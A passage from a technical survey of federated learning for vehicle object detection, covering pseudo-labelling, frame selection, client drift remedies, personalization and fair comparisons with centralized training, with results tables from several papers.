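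More data doesn't remove this error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Closer to Reality*, compare upper bounds on the error of a model after it trains on the server's $n_s$ labelled images and after it trains on the clients' $n$ unlabelled ones:

$$\text{server: } \hat{L} + d(D_s, D_t) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right) \qquad \text{clients: } \hat{L} + d(D_u, D_t) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \epsilon_p$$

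In each bound, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data and $d$ measures how much those data differ from the test data $D_t$. A large fleet has many images from varied roads, which should make the middle two terms smaller for the clients. The pseudo-labelling error $\epsilon_p$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

*FedUDG* warns that even correct pseudo-labels may reinforce shortcuts that work only in one client's conditions, and that the client's updates can spread the resulting bias to the shared model. For example, a detector that finds cars at night by their headlights will label lit cars correctly, but training on those labels will make it rely on headlights even more, which doesn't help it detect unlit parked cars.

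### From the first experiments to FedSTO

The basic idea appeared early, in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data in Smart Cities using Federated Learning* (2020), which trained a shared model on the vehicles' labelled data, used it to label the rest, and then trained again. *SemiFL* (2021) moved all the labels to the server and introduced the alternation between server and clients. It was designed for image classification, where each image needs a class but no boxes.

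Two projects from around 2023 applied the idea to driving. In *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on vehicles that each had some labelled images and unlabelled ones from their own cameras. They called the approach promising because it lets training continue as the cars collect images. In their thesis at Zenseact, *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, Ghafir and Viala Bellander studied two related tasks instead of object detection, marking the road area in an image and predicting the car's path. For path prediction, the path the driver actually took can serve as the label. The results were about as good as those of traditional methods or slightly worse. The thesis partly inspired the Federated Fleet Learning project.

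Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, trained a detector, the large version of YOLOv5, with clients that had no labels. They tested their method, FedSTO, on 20,000 BDD100K images with five object classes. The server held labelled images from cloudy weather, a quarter of the total, and three clients held unlabelled images of overcast, rainy and snowy weather.

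Training begins with 50 warm-up rounds on the server's labelled images. FedSTO then has two stages:

- **Selective training, 100 rounds.** Each client trains only the backbone on its pseudo-labels and leaves the parts that produce the boxes unchanged, so that bad pseudo-labels can't damage them directly. The server averages the backbones and trains the whole model on its labelled images.
- **Full training, 150 rounds.** Clients and server train all the weights, with an added penalty on the weight matrices $\theta$ outside the backbone: $\sum_\theta \sigma(\theta^T\theta - I) + \sigma(\theta\theta^T - I)$, where $\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The penalty is zero when a matrix is orthogonal. It discourages the detector from learning redundant features that suit only one kind of weather.

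Each client also keeps its own EMA teacher to label its images. In *SemiFL*, the shared model labels them, and *CATCHFed* (2025) still works this way for classification. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches before adding their two stages and found that local teachers raised mAP@0.5 from 0.497 to 0.553 in rain and from 0.488 to 0.553 in snow. They also use a high and a low threshold to separate reliable pseudo-labels from doubtful ones.

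The main results, in mAP@0.5, were:

| Training | Cloudy | Overcast | Rainy | Snowy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, cloudy labels only | 0.540 | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.474 | 0.511 |
| Centralized, cloudy labels and pseudo-labels | 0.598 | 0.590 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.581 |
| FedAvg with local teachers | 0.560 | 0.566 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| FedSTO, selective training only | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.567 |
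| FedSTO, both stages | 0.596 | 0.607 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Federated, all labels | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.607 | 0.585 | 0.608 |
| Centralized, all labels | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.617 | 0.597 | 0.605 |

FedSTO scored 0.082 higher than training on the server's labels alone and came within 0.012 of centralized training with every label. Selective training seems to matter most for placing boxes precisely. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, FedSTO scored 0.338 with selective training and 0.289 without it. Training on the server's labels alone scored 0.285, and centralized training with every label scored 0.357.

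The small gap between FedSTO and centralized training probably makes FedSTO look better than it is. Kim and colleagues tested each client's own version of the model on that client's weather, while a centralized model had to handle all four kinds. This may be why FedSTO beat centralized training with pseudo-labels, which used the same images and labels.

The results for less common classes are mixed. On Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, FedSTO raised AP on the server's data for four of the five classes but lowered it for trucks, from 0.302 to 0.261. Trucks missing from the pseudo-labels could explain the drop, although AP alone doesn't show whether the detector missed trucks or reported false ones. On BDD100K, with 100 clients and a tenth of them taking part in each round, AP on the clients' data rose from 0.338 to 0.589 for trucks and from 0.160 to 0.573 for buses. With a fifth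 of the clients in each round, AP for buses reached only 0.378, so these per-class figures may be quite unstable.

### Newer results with smaller gains

Sun and colleagues tested the same idea in 2025 under tighter limits. The server had only 2,000 labelled images, and the simulated clients trained at half the server's image width and height. The backbone came from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, and stayed frozen throughout. Training a Faster R-CNN with a frozen backbone at the lower resolution took 1.25 GB of memory instead of 8.89 GB. They also tested one shared model on separate images from all the weather conditions, a stricter test than Kim and colleagues used.

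In this setting, ordinary pseudo-labelling barely helped. On BDD100K, training on the server's labels alone gave an mAP@0.5 of 0.434. FedAvg with Soft Teacher gave 0.432 with three clients and 0.448 with nine, while FedSTO gave 0.410 with three and 0.445 with nine. Sun and colleagues didn't test the full FedSTO method, because the frozen backbone meant they had to leave out its selective training.

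Their own method, FedMox, reached 0.486 with three clients and 0.475 with nine. The detection head is the part of the model that outputs boxes and classes. FedMox uses several heads instead of one, and a small router selects one for each location in the image. It also blends the server's previous model into the average of the clients' models, so one round of bad pseudo-labels has less effect. With nine clients, the extra heads added 0.019 to the score and the blending added 0.008. Without the clients' data, the extra heads lowered the score to 0.426.

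FedMox also did better on Cityscapes images from cities it hadn't seen in training, with 0.464 against 0.422 for the best server-only model. The advantage was much smaller on SODA10M, a Chinese driving dataset, where FedMox with 100 clients had an mAP of 0.258, compared with 0.250 for the best server-only model. Sun and colleagues give no result for training with all the labels, so it isn't clear how much the missing labels still reduce accuracy.

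*Enhancing Object Detection in IoV* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a federated teacher and student outperformed traditional federated learning in simulation. Its method also scores each vehicle's data before combining the updates. Overall, unlabelled images can clearly improve a detector, but simply adding pseudo-labels to FedAvg isn't a reliable way to use them.

### How a car chooses which frames to keep

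Each car in a round has to select which of its own frames to train on. It could select them at random or look for unfamiliar ones. Lindberg (2026) compared these two options on the Zenseact Open Dataset in *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology.

The detector first trains on 2,000 images of city driving in daylight. Its backbone turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the program computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists. A new frame with the list $x$ gets the score

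$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T(\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a frame is from the mean relative to the usual variation. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that the matrix has an inverse. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A frame 2 units from the mean scores 1 if the difference is in the first feature and 4 if it is in the second. The car keeps a frame if its score reaches the 80th percentile of the reference images' scores.

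The filter needs regular updates. When Lindberg left it unchanged, it accepted 77% of the later frames instead of 20%, and nearly all the night frames. The better versions periodically replace the scoring model with the current detector and recompute the mean, covariance and threshold from the original 2,000 images and a sample of accepted frames. These versions accepted 21% to 27%. The original images have to stay in the reference set, because without them the filter did slightly worse than random selection.

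Lindberg compared each filter with random selection at about the same acceptance rate, over three runs. In centralized training, the four main versions improved mAP by 0.0007 to 0.0067. The best version scored 0.2416 and kept 21% of the frames. It kept a random sample of all previously accepted frames in memory and counted a frame as new only if it was far from both that sample and the original images.

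The federated test had four simulated clients: one with ordinary daytime city driving, one with city driving in bad weather or darkness, one with larger urban roads, and one with highways and country roads. At first, the bad-weather client accepted 55–60% of its frames and the ordinary city client less than 20%. By about the tenth round, all four accepted 10–20%, because the server had updated the shared reference with frames from every client. The filters beat random selection by 0.0005 to 0.0049 mAP. The best filter reached an mAP of 0.2259 with 15.5% of the frames, while training on all frames reached 0.2363.

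These gains are small and depend on the settings. With fewer rounds and more local training in each, the best filter only matched random selection, and another did worse by 0.019. Lindberg attributes the modest results to the fact that unfamiliar frames aren't always useful. A dark road with no visible objects gets a high score but teaches the detector little, while a familiar street full of pedestrians may teach it more. The dataset also consists of separate, hand-picked frames, whereas in continuous video the main task would be to remove near-copies.

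The thesis assumes that every accepted frame has correct labels, so it doesn't solve the labelling problem. Combining the filter with pseudo-labels could make that problem worse, because the filter picks the unfamiliar scenes in which a teacher trained on the server's images is most likely to be wrong. Lindberg also points out that in the federated version, the server must process the accepted frames itself to update the reference, so the images would have to leave the car. Computing the features in the car would avoid this, as long as all the cars use the same version of the scoring model.

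## Combining updates from vehicles that see different roads

The server has to combine updates from cars that drive in different places, and their data can differ in amount, object mix, appearance, camera position and resolution. In *FedCKA*, Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar (2026) divided nuScenes among five simulated clients by city, time of day and weather. The client with clear days in Boston had 265 training scenes, and the one with rainy nights in Singapore had 13. The Singapore data had on average three times as many labelled motorcycles, while the Boston data had more than twice as many cars.

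Camera position and resolution change how the same object looks. A camera mounted high on a bus shows a car from above, while a camera on another car may show it from behind. A pedestrian who is 60 pixels tall in an image 1,920 pixels wide is only 20 pixels tall after the image is resized to 640 pixels wide. FedAvg weights each vehicle's update only by the amount of data the vehicle trained on, so the weights don't account for differences in camera position or resolution.

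### Why averaging can miss the best shared model

Client drift can occur even in a model with a single weight. Suppose two cars hold the same number of images and have these losses:

$$L_A(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 \qquad L_B(w) = \tfrac{9}{2}\,(w-1)^2$$

Car A's data fit best at $w = 0$ and car B's at $w = 1$. Car B's loss has nine times the curvature of car A's, so it rises nine times as fast at the same distance from its minimum. The best shared weight is 0.9, where the two slopes, $w$ and $9(w-1)$, cancel out.

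With a learning rate of 0.1, each local step reduces car A's distance from its own minimum by 10% and car B's by 90%. If both cars take $K$ steps in every round, repeated averaging settles at

$$w^* = \frac{1 - 0.1^K}{2 - 0.9^K - 0.1^K}$$

| Local steps per round | Shared weight settles at | Mean loss of the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

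With 50 steps, each car almost reaches its own minimum, so the server averages values close to 0 and 1. The average no longer reflects that the same error in the weight raises car B's loss much more than car A's. Extra rounds don't help, because the shared weight has stopped changing. If the two curvatures were equal, the best shared weight would be 0.5, and averaging would reach it with any number of steps.

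NVIDIA's cross-border platform passes the model from one client to the next instead of averaging, but drift affects this method too. In the example, the weight would swing between 0 and 1 if each car trained for a long time, and between 0.89 and 0.99 if each took a single step.

### Keeping the clients closer together

The simplest remedy is to train for fewer local steps or with a lower learning rate, but the model then needs more rounds. Another is to start from pretrained weights, which adds no traffic between clients and server. Su and colleagues used weights pretrained on COCO. Pretraining wouldn't help in the one-weight example, where long local training moves the shared weight to 0.5 from any starting point. But a real detector has so many weights that many different settings work well for all the clients, and if training starts near one of those settings, each client has less to change.

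FedProx adds a penalty, the proximal term, for moving away from the shared model $w^t$ that the client received. Client $i$ minimises

$$L_i(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

If both cars in the example train until this sum stops falling, the shared weight settles at 0.64 with $\mu = 1$ and at 0.83 with $\mu = 9$, compared with 0.50 without the penalty. The stronger penalty also slows training, with the remaining distance shrinking by only 30% per round, compared with 70% for the weaker one. FedProx needs no extra communication, but someone has to find a good value of $\mu$.

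FedAvgM adds momentum on the server. If $\Delta^t$ is the average change that the clients return in round $t$, the server computes

$$v^{t+1} = \beta v^t + \Delta^t \qquad w^{t+1} = w^t + v^{t+1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a change that recurs in every round eventually counts ten times, while changes that alternate in direction mostly cancel out. This helps when each round includes a different small group of cars. The server stores one extra copy of the weights, and the clients do no extra work. However, momentum doesn't change where the shared weight settles, so the example would still end at 0.5. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui included server momentum in their framework for YOLOv7. A related method, FedNova, normalises each client's update for the number of local steps, so a car doesn't gain influence just by taking more steps.

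SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla L_i(w) - c_i + c\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c_i$ is an estimate of client $i$'s slope at the shared model, and $c$ is the average of these estimates over all clients. At the best shared weight of 0.9, car A's slope is 0.9 and car B's is −0.9, so $c$ is zero. Subtracting $c_i$ cancels each car's slope, so its weight stays at 0.9 however many steps it takes. With accurate corrections, SCAFFOLD removes the error that FedProx only reduces.

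The corrections are as large as the model, so sending them roughly doubles the traffic. Each client also has to keep its $c_i$ between rounds. Customers' cars would often have outdated or missing corrections, so the method suits data centres better.

### Batch normalization

Many detectors contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the features inside the network. In training, such a layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages $m$ and $v$, which the finished detector uses on the road:

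$$z = a\,\frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + b$$

The network learns $a$ and $b$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 in daytime images and 2 at night, with a variance of 4 in both. FedAvg averages these to a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. Before the scaling by $a$ and $b$, a typical daytime value then becomes 2 and a typical night value becomes −2, although both were 0 during local training. The variance is also wrong, because pooling all the images would give 20.

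FedBN leaves the batch normalization layers on the client and averages everything else. This slightly reduces network traffic, but a car that joins later needs some data of its own before it has suitable values for these layers. A car that drives both by day and at night still mixes the two conditions in its normalization statistics. Group normalization avoids running averages by computing the statistics from each image separately, but a detector pretrained with batch normalization needs further training after switching to it.

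### Giving each client part of its own model

FedBN is a simple form of personalization, in which each client ends up with a somewhat different model. Other methods keep different parts of the model local. FedRep keeps the detection head, FedSelect keeps the weights that changed most in local training, and FedMC keeps the weights to which the loss is most sensitive.

Verhoog and colleagues proposed FedCKA, which compares what the layers compute. After local training, a client runs ten of its images through its own model and the previous shared model. For each layer, it calculates the similarity of the two sets of outputs, $X$ and $Y$, by centered kernel alignment (CKA):

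$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\;\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}, \qquad K = XX^T,\; L = YY^T$$

$K$ and $L$ contain the similarity between each pair of samples in the layer's representation, and HSIC measures how closely the two sets of similarities match. The result lies between 0 and 1. The client keeps layers that score below 0.25 and sends the rest to the server, which averages each layer over the clients that sent it. The client chooses again in every round, so a layer it previously kept can return to the shared model.

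Verhoog and colleagues trained a detector that uses cameras and lidar to draw three-dimensional boxes. All methods ran for 40 rounds with one local epoch each. The scores below are nuScenes detection scores (NDS), which combine mAP with errors in properties such as an object's position, size and speed:

| Method | Boston, clear day | Boston, rainy day | Singapore, day | Singapore, clear night | Singapore, rainy night | Average |
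|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| FedAvg | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| FedDyn | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| FedBN | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| FedRep | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| FedSelect | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| FedMC | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
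| FedCKA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The average weights each condition by its number of test scenes. FedDyn, which combines a proximal term with a stored correction, did best among the methods that train one shared model, but the three daytime clients would have done better training alone than with FedDyn. Both night clients gained from every federated method because they had too little data to train a detector alone.

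FedCKA was the only method that improved on local training for all five clients. It added 2.7% to the training time and kept about 5% of the weights local by the end. With a lower threshold, it kept only 0.7% local and still averaged 0.60, a surprisingly large improvement over FedAvg's 0.37. Averaging a few layers may have caused most of FedAvg's low score, or the FedAvg baseline may have been unusually weak. Keeping batch normalization local can't explain the difference by itself, since FedBN does that and reached only 0.41. FedCKA mostly shared the head, the part that FedRep keeps local.

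These results come from one dataset and one detector, with only three test scenes for rainy nights in Singapore. Each client also represents one set of conditions, whereas a real car drives through several. The FedCKA model for clear days in Boston had its score drop from 0.65 to 0.47 on rainy nights in Singapore, though the score of a model trained only on the Boston client's data dropped to 0.15. Personalization also means the company has several models to test.

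Su and colleagues keep two complete detectors on each client, one shared and one personal, and merge their boxes. If the shared model puts the left edge of a car at pixel 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and the personal model puts it at 110 with 0.6, the merged edge is the weighted average, 104, and the merged confidence is 0.75. If only the shared model finds the car, its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.45. Merging preserves both general and local knowledge, but the vehicle has to run two detectors on every frame.

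*Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) proposes personalizing large pretrained models that handle several sensors and tasks. Vehicles would train selected modules together while each adapts the model to its own sensors.

### Updates that arrive late

FedAvg is synchronous, so the server waits for updates from all the selected cars before it averages them. The slowest car determines how long each round takes, unless the server continues without it. In asynchronous aggregation, the server changes the shared model whenever an update arrives. Fast cars no longer have to wait, but a slow car's update may be stale, meaning the car computed it from an old version of the model.

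Suppose a car downloads a model with a weight of 0.2, and its training raises the weight by 0.3. By the time the update arrives, other cars have raised the shared weight to 0.5. Adding the late change gives 0.8, although the car's own training ended at 0.5. A common remedy is to multiply the change by $(1+s)^{-a}$, where $s$ is the number of versions the car has missed and $a$ controls the strength of the reduction. With $s = 3$ and $a = 0.5$, the server adds half the change and gets 0.65.

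*Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Handling for Robust Vehicular Object Detection* (Khalil, Dege and colleagues, 2024) describes Fed2A, a method that gives newer updates more weight and penalises stale ones. However, this can bias the model. If cars in rural areas usually send their updates late because of poor coverage, rural roads will have less influence on the model. A compromise is to average the updates as soon as a fixed number, such as 20, have arrived.

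### Three tests on driving perception

Khalil and colleagues also tested whether the averaging weights should depend on object classes. They trained YOLOv8n, a small detector with about 3 million parameters, to find cars and pedestrians in nuScenes images. Each of the ten clients had ten scenes. In the uneven split, each client's data favored one class, but all clients had the same number of images. In each of the 50 rounds, five clients trained for ten local epochs.

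Their label-aware method, FedLA, calculates each client's share of the labels in every class, adds up these shares, and scales the totals so that they sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of class $j$ labels on client $i$, $n_j$ is the total for that class across participating clients, and $J$ is the number of classes. Suppose a city client has labels for 900 cars and 300 pedestrians, and a highway client has labels for 1,100 cars and no pedestrians. FedLA gives the city client a weight of (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725, while FedAvg would give each client 0.5 if they had the same number of images. One weakness of FedLA is that a client with the only labels for a rare class gets that class's full share of the weight, even if it has just three labels.

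Khalil and colleagues report that FedLA improved mAP@0.5 by 5%, or by 6% when combined with FedProx ($\mu = 0.01$). Both versions converged 30% faster than the baseline methods. Most of the gain therefore came from the label-aware weights rather than FedProx's proximal term. The server has to know each client's label counts, which Khalil and colleagues consider a small privacy risk for classes such as cars.

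Zhang and colleagues studied different camera positions, using simulated images from a bus, a truck and two groups of cars. The task was bird's-eye-view segmentation, which marks objects on a map seen from above instead of drawing boxes around them. The bus and truck clients had about 1,400 training frames each. For the two car clients, the paper lists 11,636 and 7,142 frames in its data description but 2,140 and 1,384 in its results table.

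Their method, FedDWA, adapts SCAFFOLD's corrections and gives more influence to those from clients whose predictions differ most from the shared model's. It also adds a term to the loss:

$$C \cdot D_{\text{KL}}(P_g, P_m) \cdot \lVert w_g - w_m \rVert^2$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions $P_g$ of the shared model and $P_m$ of the client's model disagree. The term works like FedProx's penalty but becomes stronger as the disagreement grows. The scores are the IoU between predicted and correct areas, in percent:

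| Method | Bus | Truck | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 5.42 | 4.16 | 13.15 | 9.41 |
| FedAvg | 5.89 | 5.89 | 14.09 | 14.61 |
| FedRep | 7.45 | 7.03 | 18.94 | 15.41 |
| FedDWA without the added term | 10.66 | 14.88 | 20.83 | 18.28 |
| FedDWA with the added term | 10.72 | 15.91 | 21.30 | 19.35 |

The truck client gained the most, but even the best scores are low. The scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from each client's best round, after which performance declined. The published formula for the server's step is worth checking before implementing FedDWA, because it adds the shared model minus the clients' models, which would move the shared model away from them.

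*Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three tests, applies federated loss exploration to traffic signs. Each client first trains alone and squares the change in every weight. The server averages these squares over the clients and rescales the averages to factors between 0 and 1. In later rounds, each client multiplies its update by these factors. If three weights moved by 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on every client, their factors are 1, 0.25 and 0, so the third weight no longer changes. Because the largest value sets the scale, one weight with an extreme change can shrink the updates to all the others.

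The experiments used 20 clients, with two in each round. A Dirichlet distribution determined each client's mix of signs, and its parameter $\alpha$ controlled how uneven the mixes were. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the most uneven setting, loss exploration beat FedAvg by 18.66 percentage points on German signs and 28.75 on Belgian ones. A detector also has to find signs in a full street scene, but this network only had to classify them in 32-by-32-pixel images. Van der Spek, van Rooijen and colleagues (2025) note in *Federated object detection for defence and security applications* that research on federated learning often focuses on such simple tasks.

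The squared changes reveal information about a client's data. In a separate test with 120 simulated clients, Yuca and colleagues used them to predict a client's most common sign with 50% to 84% accuracy, compared with about 2% for guessing. Signs can show where a car drives, so this leak matters more than leaking a count of cars. To prevent it, they split each client's numbers into random-looking shares for three servers, so that no server sees the originals. For a network with 1.7 million weights, the secure calculation took 20 seconds with two clients and 76 seconds with ten, assuming that the servers followed the protocol. Protecting against a server that breaks the protocol increased these times to 25 and 97 minutes.

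### Learning between different detectors

A server can't average a YOLO model with a Faster R-CNN, because their weights don't correspond. Knowledge distillation can still connect them, because it passes on outputs instead of weights. For detectors, it could work like this:

1. The server chooses a set of images that every client may use, such as a public driving dataset.
2. Each client's detector processes them and returns boxes with a score for every class.
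3. The server groups boxes that overlap and merges each group, giving more weight to confident predictions.
4. Each client trains its own detector to reproduce the merged boxes and scores.

The detectors' outputs on the common images are much smaller than a model. For 2,000 images with 20 boxes each and ten classes, they take up about 2.2 megabytes, compared with 125 megabytes for the detector that Verhoog and colleagues used. But clients can learn from each other only about objects that appear in the common images. Class lists may also differ between clients. If one detector has no class for trailers, the server shouldn't treat its missing box as evidence that there is no trailer.

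Su and colleagues also use distillation, but between detectors of the same design. Their server averages the clients' models, then trains the combined model to imitate each client's internal features on the server's own images. It treats each client as a separate teacher because averaging the features first would lose what each client had learned from its own roads. The method would need changes to work with detectors of different designs, because it requires weights that can be averaged and features of the same shape.

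*FedADAS* (2026) used distillation with up to 115 clients that ran different networks, and some of the training took place on small in-car computers. Its task was recognising when a driver yawns, which doesn't require matching bounding boxes. *Socialized Detector Learning* (2026) applied distillation in both directions between different object detectors.

Carmakers have a practical reason to transfer knowledge between different detection models, because a new generation of cars often has different cameras and computers. RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, a call for a master's thesis in the DREAM project, describes the usual approach as collecting new data and retraining for each platform. The student was to use the Zenseact Open Dataset to test whether knowledge could be transferred from an existing model instead. In November 2026,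 RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* announced a research paper with Zenseact on training across cars without moving images to a data centre and transferring knowledge between car generations.

### Finding the cause of a poor shared model

An average score hides most of these problems, so the server should collect results for each client and each driving condition.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
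|---|---|---|
| Local losses fall, but the averaged model gets worse | Client drift from long local training | Fewer local steps, then FedProx; SCAFFOLD if clients can store corrections |
| The score jumps up and down between rounds | A different small group of clients in each round | More clients per round, or server momentum |
| The model misses a class that few clients have | Those clients have little weight in the average | Label-aware weights, if clients may share label counts |
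| Local models work well at night, but the averaged one doesn't | Averaged batch normalization statistics | FedBN or group normalization |
| Clients with plenty of data do better alone | One model can't fit all the conditions | Personalize selected layers, or train separate models for groups of clients |
| A personalized model fails in another city | Too much adaptation to local data | Share more layers, or keep the shared model as well |
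| Accuracy drops when slow cars report | Stale updates | Discount or reject updates by age |
| The server can't match the clients' weights | Different detector designs | Distillation on common images |

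## Measuring accuracy against centralized training

To measure how federated training affects accuracy, researchers train the same detector twice, once federated and once centralized, with all the images in one place, and compare the scores. Federated training's reported effect ranges from a loss of 35 percentage points to a gain of 36. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

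### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should start from the same pretrained weights, use images of the same size and train for equally long. The last condition is harder to meet because training length can be measured in epochs or in successive steps. If five clients hold 1,120 images each and every batch has 32 images, one centralized epoch over all 5,600 images takes 175 successive steps. One local epoch takes 35 steps, which the five clients run in parallel before the server averages the results. Both methods have then used every image once, but the centralized model has gone through five times as many successive steps.

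Training both models for the same number of epochs therefore takes the same amount of computation but tends to favour centralized training. Matching the number of successive steps instead would give the clients five times as many epochs, which tends to favour federated training. The safest approach is to train both models until their scores stop improving and to report the number of epochs and successive steps for each.

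Both methods also need the same total amount of data and the same test images, which no client may train on. If each client has a personalized model, the test should include conditions that the client rarely sees, because the centralized model has to handle all conditions.

Training results vary by chance, for example with the order of the images, so each method needs several runs. Verhoog and colleagues ran each of their main 3D experiments three times, and the standard deviations of the scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points. With one run per method, a difference of half a point is weak evidence that one method is more accurate.

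How the data is split between clients matters most. If researchers assign images at random, each client gets a small sample that resembles the whole dataset, which removes the main difficulty of federated training, that data differs between clients. Splitting by city, month, weather or driving log gives each client data closer to what a real car would have.

### FedPylot: about five points below centralized training

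Quéméneur and Cherkaoui's FedPylot experiments meet most of these conditions for camera-based detection. Every YOLOv7 model started from COCO weights and trained for 150 epochs on images scaled to 640 pixels. The federated runs split the 150 epochs into 30 rounds of 5 local epochs, 15 rounds of 10, or 10 rounds of 15.

For KITTI, the server kept a random quarter of the images for testing, and five clients received equal random shares of the rest. For nuImages, ten clients shared the 67,279 training images, and the server tested on the dataset's own 16,445 validation images. Three clients had images from Boston, each from different months, and seven had images from Singapore. Five of the Singapore clients had images from the same summer months but from different driving logs. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui ran the nuImages tests once with ten broad classes and once with all 23 original classes.

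They also compared two kinds of local training. With plain FedAvg, the clients used a fixed learning rate of 0.01. With the tuned version, which they call FedOpt, the clients followed YOLOv7's standard recipe. It raises or lowers the learning rates during a warm-up and then reduces them gradually. It also uses momentum and weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large. The table gives the best mAP, in percent, over the three round lengths. The last two columns compare FedOpt with centralized training, and the relative gap is the gap divided by the centralized score.

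| Dataset | Centralized | Plain FedAvg | Tuned (FedOpt) | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 8 classes | 73.7 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 5.4 | 7% |
| nuImages, 10 classes | 52.9 | 45.4 | 47.8 | 5.1 | 10% |
| nuImages, 23 classes | 33.2 | 26.6 | 28.3 | 4.9 | 15% |

The gap is about five points in every row, but as a share of the centralized score it doubles from the first row to the last. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui conclude that the rare classes make federated training harder. The gap in points can't show this well, because a class with an AP of 3 can't lose more than 3 points. The relative gap partly avoids this problem, but only per-class scores would settle the question, and the comparison doesn't include them.

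Tuning local training added 8.8 points on KITTI, 2.4 on nuImages with ten classes, and 1.7 with 23. The centralized model used the standard recipe from the start, so the gap between it and plain FedAvg is partly due to FedAvg's weaker recipe. Tuning closed 62% of that gap on KITTI but only 26% on nuImages with 23 classes, probably because better local training can't do much about the differences between clients.

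The remaining gap on KITTI is surprising, since the clients there had similar data. The number of training steps may explain part of it. With about 5,600 training images in all, the centralized model took roughly 26,000 successive steps and each client about 5,300. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui also tried 15 combinations of server learning rate and momentum with 30 rounds, and the results fit this explanation. A higher server learning rate, which makes the shared model move further in each round, raised the KITTI score from 66.3 to 67.6. On nuImages the gains were only 0.1 points with ten classes and 0.3 with 23. The score with 23 classes reached 28.5, slightly above the best in the table.

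Changing the length of the rounds shifted scores by at most 2 points on KITTI and 0.5 on nuImages, even though longer rounds give the clients' models more time to diverge. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui attribute the small effect to the pretrained weights and their way of splitting the data.

The choice of detector affected accuracy as much as federation did. YOLOv7-W6, a larger version that used images scaled to 1,280 pixels, scored 53.1 on nuImages with ten classes after federated training. The standard YOLOv7 scored slightly lower, 52.9, with centralized training, but it runs faster.

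These figures are among the most useful available for camera-based detection, but they are somewhat optimistic because Quéméneur and Cherkaoui chose the best round and the best server settings by their test scores. They also report no repeated runs. Their clients had correct labels and never dropped out, so a large fleet of customers' cars would probably lose more accuracy.

### When federated training appears to win

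Cherukuri, Sha and Huang found the opposite in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They trained large versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 at 640 pixels, with four simulated clients for KITTI, eight for BDD100K and four for nuScenes. Each table cell gives mAP@0.5 in percent for the three detectors in that order.

| Training | KITTI | BDD100K | nuScenes |
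|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 78.4 / 81.6 / 77.6 | 58.9 / 61.4 / 60.2 | 53.2 / 56.3 / 55.9 |
| FedAvg | 82.9 / 87.5 / 84.0 | 59.3 / 61.5 / 60.5 | 57.3 / 60.6 / 59.4 |
| FedProx | 83.4 / 87.9 / 84.1 | 59.6 / 61.5 / 60.7 | 57.7 / 60.8 / 59.9 |
| FedAsync | 78.3 / 82.0 / 80.1 | 42.3 / 45.7 / 44.1 | 38.6 / 41.8 / 41.7 |

FedAvg scored higher than centralized training in all nine comparisons, including by 5.9 points for YOLOv8 on KITTI. But the centralized models trained for 10 epochs, while each client trained for 30 (10 rounds of 3 local epochs). The largest client held half of the labelled objects in KITTI. If it also held half of the images, its 30 local epochs took as many steps as 15 epochs on the full dataset, which is 1.5 times as many as the centralized model took.

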